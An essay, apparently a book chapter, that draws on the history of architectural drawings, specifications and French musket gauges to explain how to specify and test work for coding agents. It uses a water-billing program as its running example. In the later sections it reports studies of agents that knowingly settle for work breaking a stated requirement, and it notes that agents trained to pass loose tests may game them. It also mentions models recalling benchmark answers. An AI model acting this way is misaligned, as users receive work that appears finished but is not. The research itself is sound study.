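One of the earliest surviving drawings attached to a building contract shows the front of the Palazzo Sansedoni in Siena, with a half-basement, a ground floor and three upper floors, each with five pointed windows. Historians usually date the contract to 1340, though the Italian state's heritage catalogue, in SIGECweb's *Palazzo Sansedoni*, gives 1339. The document measures about half a metre by 1.2 metres, according to Edge of Law's *Construction Contracts, Medieval Style* (2011), a blog post by a lecturer in architectural history, and the drawing takes up more than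 half of it. The text names the parties, describes the work, and sets out the money and the time allowed.

Moreira da Silva's *O desenho Sansedoni* summarises the historian Franklin Toker's research on the Sansedoni drawing. Like a modern elevation, the drawing shows the front of the building straight on and to scale, with dimensions and written notes. But it doesn't show the curve of the street, and it gives little detail on how the doors and windows vary, so the masons had to fit the front to the curve and settle the openings themselves. Toker described this as design "by remote control", but thought the drawing recorded an idea for the building and was too sparse to guide its construction. Still, it was enough for masons who already shared the customs of their trade.

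Later architects added more explanation to their drawings. *Into the Fold* (Donetti, 2021) describes five drawings for a new staircase at the Medici villa at Poggio a Caiano. The office of Antonio da Sangallo the Younger posted them to the pope, probably around 1520. The changes would have been hard to notice without standing in front of the villa, so one caption explains that some projections beside the stairs did not exist yet but were planned. Antonio seems to have sketched further explanations in chalk when he discussed the drawings with the pope in Rome.

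Stonecutters had methods for drawing particular curved or sloping stones, but the French mathematician Gaspard Monge worked out a general method in the 1760s, while teaching at a school for military engineers. He taught it publicly in Paris in 1795 as "descriptive geometry". The draughtsman projects an object straight down onto a horizontal plane to make the plan, and straight back onto a vertical plane to make the elevation. He then imagines folding the two planes out flat, so that both views fit on one sheet with the two images of each point lined up. If the plan gives a point's position as (*x*, *y*) and the elevation gives (*x*, *z*), its position in space is (*x*, *y*, *z*).

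A builder can then find lengths that neither the plan nor the elevation shows. Suppose a rafter runs 2 metres east and 3 metres north while rising 6 metres. It measures about 3.6 metres on the plan and 6.3 on an elevation seen from the south. Its true length is √(2² + 3² + 6²), or 7 metres. Monge's method supplied the geometry that Alberti's scaled drawings had lacked. It also let draughtsmen construct true angles and the lines where curved surfaces meet, so a mason could take the shape of a stone from paper.

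Even exact views define only what they show. A cube and a wedge can both have a square plan and a square front elevation, so the builder needs a side view to tell them apart. No view shows which stone to use or how well it should be finished.

The nearest equivalent of a scaled drawing for an agent is an interface definition, which specifies what data passes between two programs and in what form. The billing manager could specify that the fourth item on each line of the printing firm's file is the amount due, in pence, filling ten characters. This fixes where the amount appears and in what form, but not how the new program should calculate it.

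### Sending a part at full size

Full-size templates avoid the need for scale. Italian architects drew the profile of a cornice or column base on paper and cut it out, and the carver held it against the stone. *Tracing Michelangelo's modani at San Lorenzo* (Foote, 2019) examines templates that Michelangelo made for his carvers in Florence between 1523 and 1534. Few other examples survive, because builders used them up on site. Alberti and Palladio sent templates to distant projects, where the templates carried the architect's authority. A contract for the church of Santa Maria delle Carceri in Prato required one carver to follow Giuliano da Sangallo's template.

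A template gives the exact profile of a moulding but leaves out everything else, including how far the moulding runs and what happens at the corner. Sample inputs and outputs given to an agent are similarly exact but incomplete. A set of meter readings with the correct bill beside it settles that case to the penny, but the agent has to infer the rule for calculating the bill. A mock-up, such as a picture of the finished bill or a screen whose buttons do nothing, is more like a full-size model of a façade, because it shows what the customer will see but not what the software has to do to produce it.

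| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | Whatever the builder can observe in it | Which features matter and which are faults | Reference program |
| Procedure | The steps and their order | How the result will look in a new case | Calculation written out in steps |
| Scaled drawing | Size and position of the parts shown | Materials, finish and anything hidden | Interface definition |
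| Full-size template or model | One part or surface, exactly | The rest of the work | Sample inputs and outputs, or a mock-up |

### How well agents read what they are shown

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real construction documents, in which drawings and specifications depend on each other. Most of the team work at Nomic, a company that makes tools for reading such documents. They collected public documents and planted errors in some of them, such as a reference to a drawing that doesn't exist or a changed value in a specification. The 196 tasks ranged from checking one sheet to comparing several documents. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task once in their usual coding harnesses, and again with Nomic's tools, which convert drawings into structured text with links between related parts.

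Agents often failed because they never found the right sheet. On tasks that involved finding conflicts between drawings and specifications, the four models scored 26 to 55 out of 100 with their usual tools and 50 to 72 with Nomic's. On tasks that involved finding a particular drawing, they scored 67 to 83 with their usual tools and 83 to 100 with Nomic's. The gain is plausible, but Nomic was testing its own product, and there were only 28 tasks of these two kinds.

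The tools didn't help agents read drawings. In one set of tasks, the agent had to check whether a note on a drawing correctly described the part it pointed to. Agents scored close to 100% when the words alone revealed the error, but 5% when they had to follow a line from the note to the part. In 77% of all runs, they used a program that extracts a document's text and discards most of its layout. Some agents also converted nearly every document into images, but did no better on the visual tasks. Mankodiya and colleagues used models from early 2026, and newer ones may read drawings much better. Until someone has tested them, a designer shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that a picture and a specification disagree, and should put anything important in a mock-up in the text as well.

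This evidence concerns pictures and text, so it doesn't settle whether an agent learns more from examples or from descriptions. Gonzalez's Symphony trial doesn't settle it either, because it tested only a description. Her other case, YAML, suggests that adding tests to a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a correct implementation.

There is still a good reason to use both descriptions and examples. A description covers cases that no example includes, but two readers can interpret it differently. An example is hard to misread for the case it shows, but many different rules may fit it, just as a cube and a wedge can match the same two views in a drawing. The choice of examples therefore matters much more than their number. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about how a billing program should behave, which allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different programs. A bill whose total depends on the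 answer to one of these questions rules out half of the remaining programs, so ten such bills, one for each question, could in principle identify the right program. A thousand ordinary bills that involve none of the questions would rule out no programs.

### Twelve bills

The water company's old billing program is an example that still runs, so the agent can use it to calculate a bill for any account. Telling the agent to match the old program has the same drawback as Horwood's contract, because the agent would copy the program's faults too.

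Suppose the old program drops a customer's low-income discount whenever the company replaces the meter, and for years a clerk has put it back by hand. An agent that matches the program will copy the fault into the new code, and the clerk will have to keep restoring the discount. An agent that matches the archive of past bills will find some that don't follow the old rules and may invent a rule to fit them. The manager knows the right answer, but it isn't written in the program or the archive.

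The manager therefore chooses twelve past bills, checks each total and corrects it if it is wrong, and adds a sentence to each bill explaining what it is meant to show.

| Bills chosen | What they settle |
|---|---|
| 3 ordinary bills: a house with a meter, a house without one, and a shop | The usual calculation and layout |
| 3 with a tariff change: early, late and on the last day of the period | How to divide the charge, and which rate applies on the day of the change |
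| 2 with a charge that ends in exactly half a penny | Which way to round |
| 2 from meters that have passed 99,999 and started again from zero | How to calculate use when the new reading is lower |
| 2 for customers with the low-income discount and a new meter | The discount continues, so the old totals are wrong |

The tariff bills need to be chosen carefully, because a wrong method can sometimes produce the right charge. Suppose a customer uses 36 cubic metres of water in 90 days, and the price rises from £2.00 to £2.20 per cubic metre. The company divides the use between the two prices according to the number of days at each. If the new price starts on day 46, halfway through, the charge is £75.60, but a program that wrongly applied the average of the two prices would also get £75.60. If the new price starts on day 61, the right charge is £74.40 and the wrong method still gives £75.60,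 so only this second bill reveals the mistake.

Showing the rounding rule takes two example bills for a similar reason. Programs may round an exact half-penny up, down or to the nearest even penny, and some programming languages round to the even penny by default. A charge of £12.345 becomes £12.35 if halves go up and £12.34 under either of the other rules. A second charge, of £12.355, distinguishes those two rules. It becomes £12.35 if halves go down and £12.36 if they go to the even penny.

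A more precise instruction would now tell the agent to match what the old program calculates, except where the twelve bills and their notes show a different result, and to apply each correction to every account of the same kind. Without that last part, an agent could restore the discount only for the two customers in the examples.

The manager leaves bills with overestimated readings out of the samples because the company hasn't decided whether to refund or credit those customers. If a sample showed a refund, the agent might treat it as the company's decision and apply it to every such account.

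## Writing the requirements

Twelve example bills cover twelve cases and a few rules. The agent depends on written requirements for everything else, and architects have published advice on writing them since the early nineteenth century.

### Advice from the handbooks

Alfred Bartholomew, an English architect, published *Specifications for Practical Architecture* in 1840. NBS's history of specifications quotes his complaint that vague documents left builders to "exercise imagination" about what the writers meant. He thought the position of a single word could determine who paid hundreds or even thousands of pounds.

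He strongly recommended giving each matter its own paragraph. A writer who describes several things together has to add exceptions, and the reader may not know what each exception applies to. If a clause reads "doors and window frames of painted pine, except oak in the hall", the builder can't tell whether the hall's window frames should be oak.

Bartholomew also numbered his clauses so that later ones could refer to earlier ones instead of repeating them. Where a detail depended on the job, he left a blank. His clause for a brick drain gives the bore as 12 inches but leaves gaps for where the drain starts and ends, so an architect who copied the clause could not accidentally copy where another building's drain ran. He advised architects to reuse and improve the parts of their old specifications that still applied, and to write new text only where the job needed it. Reuse helps because if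 a clause has been used on several buildings, a builder has probably already tried to misread it.

One drawback of reuse, which Bartholomew didn't mention, is that people rarely delete anything. *Going into the mould*, Lloyd Thomas's essay on architectural specifications, describes firms keeping clauses that nobody could explain or dared to leave out. Companies that keep standing instructions for agents risk the same thing. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study of 320 runs with two coding agents. When nothing in the task corrected an out-of-date instruction file, the agents followed the file rather than the existing code in about 90% of their choices.

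In 1913 the textbook author Richard Kirby told engineering students to use short sentences and few pronouns, and to give directions, not suggestions. Horace Peaslee went further in a 1939 article and replaced full sentences with short phrases. For example, "Waterproofing shall not be applied at temperatures lower than 50 degrees F." became "Temperature for application: 50°F. - minimum." Architects in the United States quickly adopted this form. It omits "shall", which is harmless when a contract already makes every line binding.

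Kirby's advice may matter more for an agent than Peaslee's, because an agent has signed no contract. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, interviewed a programmer whose team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. EPIC collects 40 practices from the best specifications in 114 open-source projects. One of its ten measures of quality is Bartholomew's rule that each requirement should state a single thing. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded changes in the third of projects with the best specifications, against 20.4% in the worst third. But the best third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the worst, so the difference may be due more to the teams than to their specifications.

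An agent can fail to meet even a fairly clear requirement. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes runs in which an agent considered a solution that met a requirement and then chose one that didn't. In one task, a program converted incoming data into records, and some fields failed to convert. The agent had to write a function to repair those fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", those that had already converted. It first planned to change only the failed fields. Then it switched to merging all the new data, which could overwrite good fields, and wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its solution failed two of 69 tests.

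Wang and Zhang sort the reasons agents give into four types: the agent reinterprets the requirement, assumes that some cases won't arise, settles for a weaker version, or decides that the requirement conflicts with another. In this task, one sentence contained both the repair and the limit on it. Bartholomew would have put the limit in its own clause, such as "New data must not change a field that has already converted." That would have left less room for reinterpretation, though nobody has tested whether it would have changed the agent's choice.

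### Four kinds of clause

A method clause states how the builder must do the work. In 1934, for example, the architect Val Harding specified a concrete house at Farnham Common, near Slough. Lloyd Thomas reports that the workers had to rub down the outside walls with a wood float while the concrete was still green, sand them until perfectly smooth, and on no account use a cement grout. A method clause is useful when the quality of the work is hard to measure afterwards, or when the designer knows more about the process than the builder does. But it ties the builder to a method that may not be the best one, and the designer may be liable if the method fails.

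A performance clause states what the finished work must do and leaves the method open. Britain's National Building Specification, a collection of standard clauses, has one for glazing. The architect fills in the maximum solar energy the glass may let through, the minimum light it must let through, and the minimum sound reduction, and the contractor may use any glass that meets those figures. This works well when someone can measure the result and the contractor knows the market better than the architect does. But two kinds of glass can meet every figure and still look different, so the clause leaves to chance anything the architect cares about but doesn't measure.

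Naming a product is the simplest way to write a clause. Bartholomew's drain was to be lined with "pure quick Parker's cement", named after James Parker, who patented the material in 1796. Designers often add "or equal" so that other suppliers can compete. This saves the designer from describing the product, but someone must later decide whether a substitute is equal in strength, setting time, colour or all three. A named product suits a part that has to match something already in use. Kirby advised against specifying either brands or methods.

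The designer can also refer to a published standard. A 1985 handbook quoted by Lloyd Thomas allows ready-mixed concrete "to BS 5328: 1981". This short reference incorporates a whole document that specialists have already debated. Such references suit ordinary matters the industry agrees on. The date matters because a later edition may have different rules, and so does any choice the standard leaves to the user.

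Real clauses often mix the four. The National Building Specification's clause for cast stone has blanks for a manufacturer and product reference, sets a minimum strength, and cites a British Standard.

### How method clauses lost ground

British specifications were full of method clauses until the 1960s. The first National Building Specification, published in 1973, almost eliminated them. One of its developers told Lloyd Thomas that the aim was to describe "work in place", the finished result instead of the process.

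Lloyd Thomas compares Harding's house with a South London school designed in 1961, also in concrete. The school's architect forbade rubbing down and required moulds of new, rough-sawn timber with a pronounced grain, so that the pattern of the wood would stay on the walls. Both buildings could pass the same strength test, but the architects got opposite surfaces by controlling what the workers did.

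According to specifiers who spoke to Lloyd Thomas, contractors now have more control over the choice of materials, and it is harder to ask for anything outside the industry's norms. The digital version offers a menu of materials that takes a lot of work to override. These accounts come from an unstated number of people, and Lloyd Thomas clearly regrets the change. Still, it makes sense that a designer who may describe only results will find unusual ones harder to get, because the builder will use the usual process, which may not produce them.

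The US Defense Department made a similar change in June 1994, when William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed services to state performance requirements and use commercial standards wherever practicable. Programmes now needed a waiver to impose a military specification. Perry wanted cheaper equipment and access to commercial firms that would not work to military rules.

In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, investigated why so many new systems were proving unreliable or hard to maintain in operational tests. It partly blamed the reforms of the 1990s. Most programmes had stopped repeatedly testing and fixing equipment during development to make it more reliable, and no longer used the military standards that described this work. The Defense Department had also lost many experienced staff in the same years, so nobody can say how much the change in specifications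 contributed.

Reliability fits naturally in a performance clause, but a buyer can't measure it properly until the equipment is nearly finished. A method clause that requires a particular testing programme gives the buyer something to check much earlier. The billing manager has a similar problem, because staff must be able to maintain the code for ten years and no test on Monday can measure whether they will. So besides specifying the programming language, the manager can reasonably require a written explanation of each tariff rule.

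### From requirements to code

Since 2025 many programmers have adopted *spec-driven development*, in which a person and an agent write a specification before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) defines it partly by the rule that when the code and the specification disagree, the team either corrects the code or openly amends the specification. The paper reviews research and practitioners' writing, and presents its account as a first step towards agreement, not a tested theory.

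Two of the best-known tools are Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried both in September 2025. In Kiro, the work went through these steps:

1. **Requirements.** Kiro writes a list of "user stories", which say who wants something and why. Each has acceptance criteria in a fixed form, such as "Given a customer with the low-income discount, when the company replaces the meter, then the next bill still includes the discount."
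2. **Design.** A second document describes the program's parts, its data, how it handles errors and how to test it.
3. **Tasks.** Kiro divides the design into a list of tasks, each with the numbers of the requirements it serves.
4. **Code.** The agent carries out the tasks, and the person can run them one at a time and review the changes.

Spec Kit begins with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change. The agent then writes a specification, a plan and a task list from templates, with checklists for questions the person still has to answer. One of Böckeler's specifications consisted of eight files. The constitution resembles the standard clauses that an architect's office reused from job to job, and the other files resemble the text written for one building.

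The makers of these tools generally want the specification to describe what to build and leave the method for the plan, but users often ignore this. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and a language model's classification of 1,000 documents from 266 active projects. It estimates that 77.6% of specifications contain some detail of how to write the program. Practitioners added this detail where they didn't trust the agent, or where the agent could not have known something, such as how the company's other systems exchange data.

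These are sound reasons for a method clause, and Harding had much the same ones in 1934. But such clauses go out of date. About three quarters of the specifications with this kind of detail name particular functions, files, data structures or software versions, which programmers may change without altering what the program does.

### Lists of work

In building, the equivalent of the task list is the bill of quantities, an itemised and measured list of all the work in a job. A surveyor prepares it from the drawings and specification before contractors bid. For example, one of Bartholomew's clauses calls for brick piers 9 inches square and 9 inches high under a floor, each on a footing 13½ inches square and 6 inches high. If the drawings show 40 piers, the surveyor enters about 42 cubic feet of brickwork for the piers and footings together. Each bidder then fills in a price per cubic foot.

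Before builders in London contracted in gross, surveyors measured the work after the craftsmen had finished it. With a bill of quantities, surveyors measure the work in advance, so every bidder prices the same quantities and no one wins the contract by miscounting the piers. If the client later wants ten more piers, the parties have already agreed on a rate. The client can also pay in stages, according to how much of each item the builder has finished.

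An agent's task list is useful mainly as a memory. Abdo and Brom followed nine pieces of work, four of them software, in which agents ticked off tasks on a list as they finished them. After interruptions, the agents resumed from the ticked boxes and the logs. This helps on a 30-hour job, where the model may lose track of what it did earlier.

A bill of quantities shows how much each item is worth, but a task list usually has no quantities, so an agent that has ticked 90 of 100 boxes may still have most of the work left to do. The surveyor who measures the brickwork usually works for the client, or at least not for the bricklayer. In Abdo and Brom's projects, by contrast, the agent that directed the work also ran the checks and recorded the results, an arrangement they identify as the weak point.

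Wang and Zhang's experiment suggests that an agent gains little from checking its work against a list of requirements it wrote itself. An agent that has already judged a solution acceptable will probably mark the requirement as met. In the experiment, an agent attempted 113 long programming tasks four times each and completed 44.25% of them. It completed the same share when it had to break the task into separate requirements and check its work against each one. The share rose to 50.22% when the agent instead had to report, before writing code, where it planned to depart from the requirements, and then reconsider.

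### What the experiments found

Several experiments have tested whether better requirements produce better programs. The results depend a good deal on how much the agent could learn from sources other than the requirements.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, took five faults from real open-source software and described each in 12 ways, most of them based on Spec Kit's template. An agent using the model Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. Cutting a full specification down to a bare user story raised the cost by 29.7% but had no credible effect on how often the agent fixed the fault. There was little room for an effect, since the agent fixed four of the five faults at least 98% of the time. Removing the concrete cases in "given, when, then" form made the agent take 7% more steps, while removing the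 general prose description of success made no measurable difference.

With harder tasks, the content of the request did affect success. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the requests for 381 programming tasks to vary the information they contained, and gave them to seven models. When the task was to fix a fault, stating what the program should do raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Instructions for reproducing the fault had no measurable effect, probably because an agent can work those out by running the program. For new features, stating the reason for the request added up to 7 points. Whether the wording was formal or casual made little difference, though the study did not compare "must" with "should".

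Detail seems to matter most when the agent has no existing program to consult. In *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems*, a 2026 paper on building whole applications, Android apps that agents built from full descriptions passed 31.7% of test suites, while those built from partial descriptions passed 18.3%. The billing program falls somewhere between this case and Smékal's faults, because the agent can read the old code, but the code doesn't show that a clerk routinely puts the discounts back.

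None of this shows that the whole sequence of documents is worth having. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) had agents add 32 features to five open-source projects, with and without Spec Kit's steps. Another model scored the results out of five. The average was 3.46 when the agent went straight to the code, 3.51 when it first wrote a specification, plan and task list, and 3.66 when the agents also checked each document against the existing software. But when people compared unlabelled results for six features, they chose the version without these checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, and called it a tie 33 times.

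*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) has the agent improve the requirements itself. It collects information from the existing code, writes structured requirements, and generates a program and tests from them. If the program fails a test, WiseSpec looks for a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirements and revises them. Tian tested it on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks with two models, and it solved 2 to 11 more tasks per hundred than Claude Code running on the same model. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, it solved 56 of 100 tasks on the hardest benchmark and Claude Code solved 53, a difference that could easily be chance. WiseSpec also gets several attempts at each task, which may account for some of its advantage. It can recover only requirements that can be found in the code, so it would not discover that the water company wants the discount to continue.

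A longer specification did not always lead to better programs in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), a study of moving software from one system to another. Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, and Google's Gemini wrote one of about 193. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide by an advocate of the practice, repeats a claim that specifications refined by people cut errors by up to 50%, but none of the experiments above found an effect of that size.

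### The case against planning so much

Critics see spec-driven development as a return to the heavy upfront planning that Fowler argued against. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit's files were so repetitive that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. The agent still didn't follow everything in them. It mistook notes describing existing code for instructions to write it, and created duplicates.

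Böckeler compares the most ambitious version, in which people edit only the specification, with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from formal descriptions. Model-driven development never caught on for business software because the descriptions were awkward to write and limited what programmers could do. Language models remove some of those limits but may produce a different program each time. Gonzalez objects that a sufficiently detailed specification is already code, which adds to the doubt about how much work the extra writing saves.

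The added expense and time are fairly clear. With specifications, one team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and took about twice as long, and could not prove that the code was better. Most practitioners interviewed found agents more reliable with specifications, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period.

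Díaz and colleagues reply that good teams revise the specification repeatedly, before and between pieces of work, rather than planning everything at once. That answers the criticism for a team that is present to make the revisions. The billing manager will be away and has to do more of the planning on Friday, so the main decision is how to spend those few hours.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from the person working out what they want, even if the agent never reads it. They propose testing this by having some people write a specification and then withhold it from the agent. If they are right, a manager who has Kiro generate 16 criteria and only skims them spends time on a specification but misses its main benefit. Thinking through and writing a three-page specification would be a better use of that time.

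### One rounding rule in four clauses

Suppose the two rounding samples show that half-pennies round up. The full rule requires rounding each line before adding. The manager could write it as any of the four kinds of clause, but a quick draft of each leaves something unspecified.

| Kind | First draft | What the agent could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Round each line to whole pence, with half-pennies rounded up, then add the lines. | A credit of £12.345 is a negative amount, so "up" could mean £12.34 or £12.35 |
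| Performance | Each line must be in whole pence and within half a penny of the exact charge. The total must equal the sum of the lines. | Both £12.34 and £12.35 are within half a penny of £12.345 |
| Named product | Round each line with Python's decimal module, or equal. | The module rounds half-pennies to the nearest even penny unless told otherwise |
| Standard | Round each line according to IEEE 754. | This standard for computer arithmetic defines five ways of rounding |

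The performance clause looks the most careful, but it allows exactly the mistake the manager wants to prevent. A method clause suits this rule better, because the company knows the steps, they are short, and it has no reason to let the agent choose others. After checking how past bills rounded credits, the manager writes:

- **21. Lines.** Round each line to whole pence before adding the lines.
- **22. Half-pennies.** Round an exact half-penny away from zero, for charges and credits alike (the rule called roundTiesToAway in IEEE 754).
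- **23. Total.** The total must equal the sum of the lines as printed.
- **24. Reason.** Customers add up their bills and complain if the total is a penny out.

Clause 23 is a performance clause. Anyone unsure what "away from zero" means can check the reference in clause 22. The reason given in clause 24 may help with a case the manager hasn't foreseen, such as a two-page bill with a subtotal on each page.

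Other requirements need different kinds of clauses. A performance clause is enough for the 5 a.m. finish. For the printing firm's file, the manager cites the firm's published layout by version number instead of describing it again.

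## Turning requirements into checks

Anyone with a calculator can check one bill against the manager's rounding clauses, but 400,000 bills are too many to check by hand. The manager needs checks that a computer can apply and that give the same answer whoever runs them. French arms makers worked on much the same problem in the eighteenth century, first with cannonballs and then with muskets.

### Replacing the inspector's eye

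French inspectors had long used a ring as wide as a gun's barrel to find cannonballs that were too big. They judged by eye whether a ball was too small, which mattered because a loose ball flies less far and less accurately. Jean-Baptiste Vaquette de Gribeauval, an officer who reformed the French artillery from the 1760s, wanted a firmer test. According to a London Review of Books review of Ken Alder's history *Engineering the Revolution*, Gribeauval's supporters suspected inspectors of being too close to the people whose work they examined, sometimes through financial ties.

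The reformers added a slightly narrower ring that a good ball must not pass through. Engineers now call the wider ring a go gauge and the narrower one a no-go gauge. A gauge is a physical tool for accepting or rejecting a part without relying on anyone's judgement. A ball that should measure between 116 and 118 millimetres should pass through a 118-millimetre ring but not a 116-millimetre one. The difference between the rings' diameters sets the tolerance, the stated amount by which a part may differ from its nominal size and still pass.

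Gauges only help if they all match, so the reformers had them all made at the Strasbourg arsenal. Each province had its own units, so the reformers also sent standard copper measuring rods to every arsenal (Berkowitz and Dumez, 2016, *The Gribeauval system, or the issue of standardization in the 18th century*). Inspectors now checked every delivery, and one captain marvelled that a wheel rim made in Auxonne would fit a hub made in Strasbourg or Metz. But the closer fit between ball and barrel meant gunners could no longer fire red-hot shot, because heating made the balls too big to load.

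Measurement did not end every argument either. In 1764 Gribeauval tested his lighter guns against the old ones. Several of his opponents sat on the committee, and the garrison's officers watched. A critic still dismissed the trials as "mysterious operations".

Honoré Blanc, a gunsmith whom Gribeauval supported, tried to make musket locks (the firing mechanisms) from interchangeable parts. Gunsmiths normally filed the parts of each lock until they fitted one another, so a spare from another lock seldom fitted. Blanc's workers instead used gauges and guides to file every part to match a model. In 1785 he showed Thomas Jefferson, then American minister to France, the parts of 50 locks sorted into compartments. Brand's *PRECISION* quotes Jefferson's report that he assembled several locks himself, "taking pieces at hazard as they came to hand", and that they fitted perfectly.

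Jefferson assembled only "several" locks, which is a small sample. If he assembled five and all five worked, the true success rate could still have been as low as 55%, because at that rate all five would work about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Under Napoleon, the new head of the artillery, Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi, ran his own tests and found that as few as 3% of Blanc's locks were interchangeable. Gassendi opposed interchangeable parts, so his figure deserves as much suspicion as Blanc's demonstration. The two tests may also have used different kinds of locks. Blanc could choose which ones to show Jefferson, while his later factory at Roanne was making ten thousand locks a year and still finishing many parts by hand.

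Gassendi also argued that imperfect parts don't matter if the weapon works as a whole. That is a reasonable objection to many inspections, but not to this one, because the army wanted to replace broken parts on the battlefield, and a part's exact size matters if someone will need to replace it separately.

The factory at Roanne closed in 1807. Ken Alder blames opposition from the established arms industry, although *Review of “Engineering the Revolution” by Ken Alder* (2014) recalls that a reader of an earlier history could conclude that French metalworking was not ready for interchangeable parts. In 1998 Alder went further, arguing that the artisans and merchants who supplied the state exploited whatever freedom a drawing or standard left them, and that the engineers responded with stricter drawings and tolerances. In his account, engineers came to prefer plans and elevations like Monge's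 partly because these left less to interpret than freehand or perspective drawings. The artisans had good reasons to resist, because their livelihoods depended on being able to negotiate.

Developers often train agents to pass tests. If a test is loose, an agent may therefore produce work that passes without being good, much as a contractor protecting a livelihood might.

### What each gauge should test

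In 1905 William Taylor, an English lens and instrument maker, worked out a rule for designing go and no-go gauges. A go gauge should test all the features of a part together, and a no-go gauge should test each feature separately.

Suppose a rectangular hole should be 10 to 10.1 millimetres wide and 20 to 20.1 long. The go gauge is a block of 10 by 20 millimetres. If it slides in, the hole is big enough in both directions and its sides are straight enough. Measuring the width and length separately could accept a hole that is wide enough everywhere but too bent for the block to fit.

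The inspector needs one no-go gauge for the width and another for the length. A single no-go block of 10.1 by 20.1 millimetres would not fit into a hole 10.05 millimetres wide and 25 long, because the hole is too narrow for it, so the inspector would accept a hole nearly five millimetres too long.

The same reasoning applies to software. The billing manager's go test runs a set of accounts through the whole program, from meter reading to print file, and requires every part to work at once. The no-go tests use records that the program should reject, and each record should have only one fault. If a test record has no account number and a meter reading dated 2062, the program may reject it only because of the missing number. The test would then pass even if the program accepts readings with future dates.

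### Small errors that add up

Parts can each pass their own check and still not fit when assembled. Suppose ten wall panels are each specified as 1,000 millimetres wide, with a tolerance of 2 millimetres either way. If all ten are 2 millimetres too wide, the row is 20 millimetres too long for its opening. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the row's length (a common measure of spread) grows with the square root of the number of panels. Ten panels with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre each make a row with a standard deviation of about 3.2 millimetres.

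Rounding works the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the water company's 400,000 bills has a single charge. Rounding to a whole penny changes it by at most half a penny, so an obvious check is to accept any bill within half a penny of the exact charge. The possible effect on the company's total depends on how the errors combine:

- If every error runs the same way, the total shifts by 400,000 × £0.005 = £2,000.
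- If the errors are random and independent, the standard deviation of the total is (£0.01/√12) × √400,000, or about £1.83. The first factor is the standard deviation of an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range one penny wide.

Rounding errors can easily all go in the same direction, for example if houses without meters all pay the same flat charge. If all 400,000 customers owed exactly £12.345, clause 22 of the manager's instructions would round every bill up to £12.35, and the company would collect £2,000 more than its tariff allows. Every bill would pass its individual check, so only a check on the total would reveal the difference.

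That second check needs its own tolerance, because clause 22 causes a small drift in the total. If exact charges come in tenths of a penny and all ten possible last digits are equally common, one charge in ten ends in exactly half a penny and rounds up. The other errors cancel, so the average error is a twentieth of a penny, or £200 over 400,000 bills. Random errors would rarely move the total by more than three standard deviations, about £5.50. A limit of £10 either side of zero would cover those errors but not the drift, so it would reject a program that followed the instructions perfectly. The manager should work out the expected drift first and set the limit around that.

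The check on the total can't replace the check on each bill either, because overcharging one customer by £50 and undercharging another by £50 leaves the total unchanged.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

An automatic test of an agent's work can make the same two errors as a badly sized gauge. It can reject good work or pass bad work. How much each error matters depends on how good the work is to begin with. Suppose a test rejects 10% of good work and passes 20% of bad work:

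| | Agent is right 60% of the time | Agent is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work accepted, out of 100 attempts | 62 | 83 |
| Share of accepted work that is bad | 13% | 2% |
| Work rejected, out of 100 attempts | 38 | 17 |
| Share of rejected work that is good | 16% | 53% |

As agents improve, a larger share of their apparent failures are caused by flawed tests. This seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. AI companies used the set for about eighteen months to compare their models. The model receives the existing code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair is correct. Three software engineers had already screened each problem.

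OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test only worked with a function named *get_annotation*, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

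These percentages apply only to the problems that were difficult for o3, so they amount to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the published examples are easy to verify, and the audit also reflected badly on its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. On one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that must have been in its training data. All the models that OpenAI examined could recall some of the original solutions or problem descriptions.

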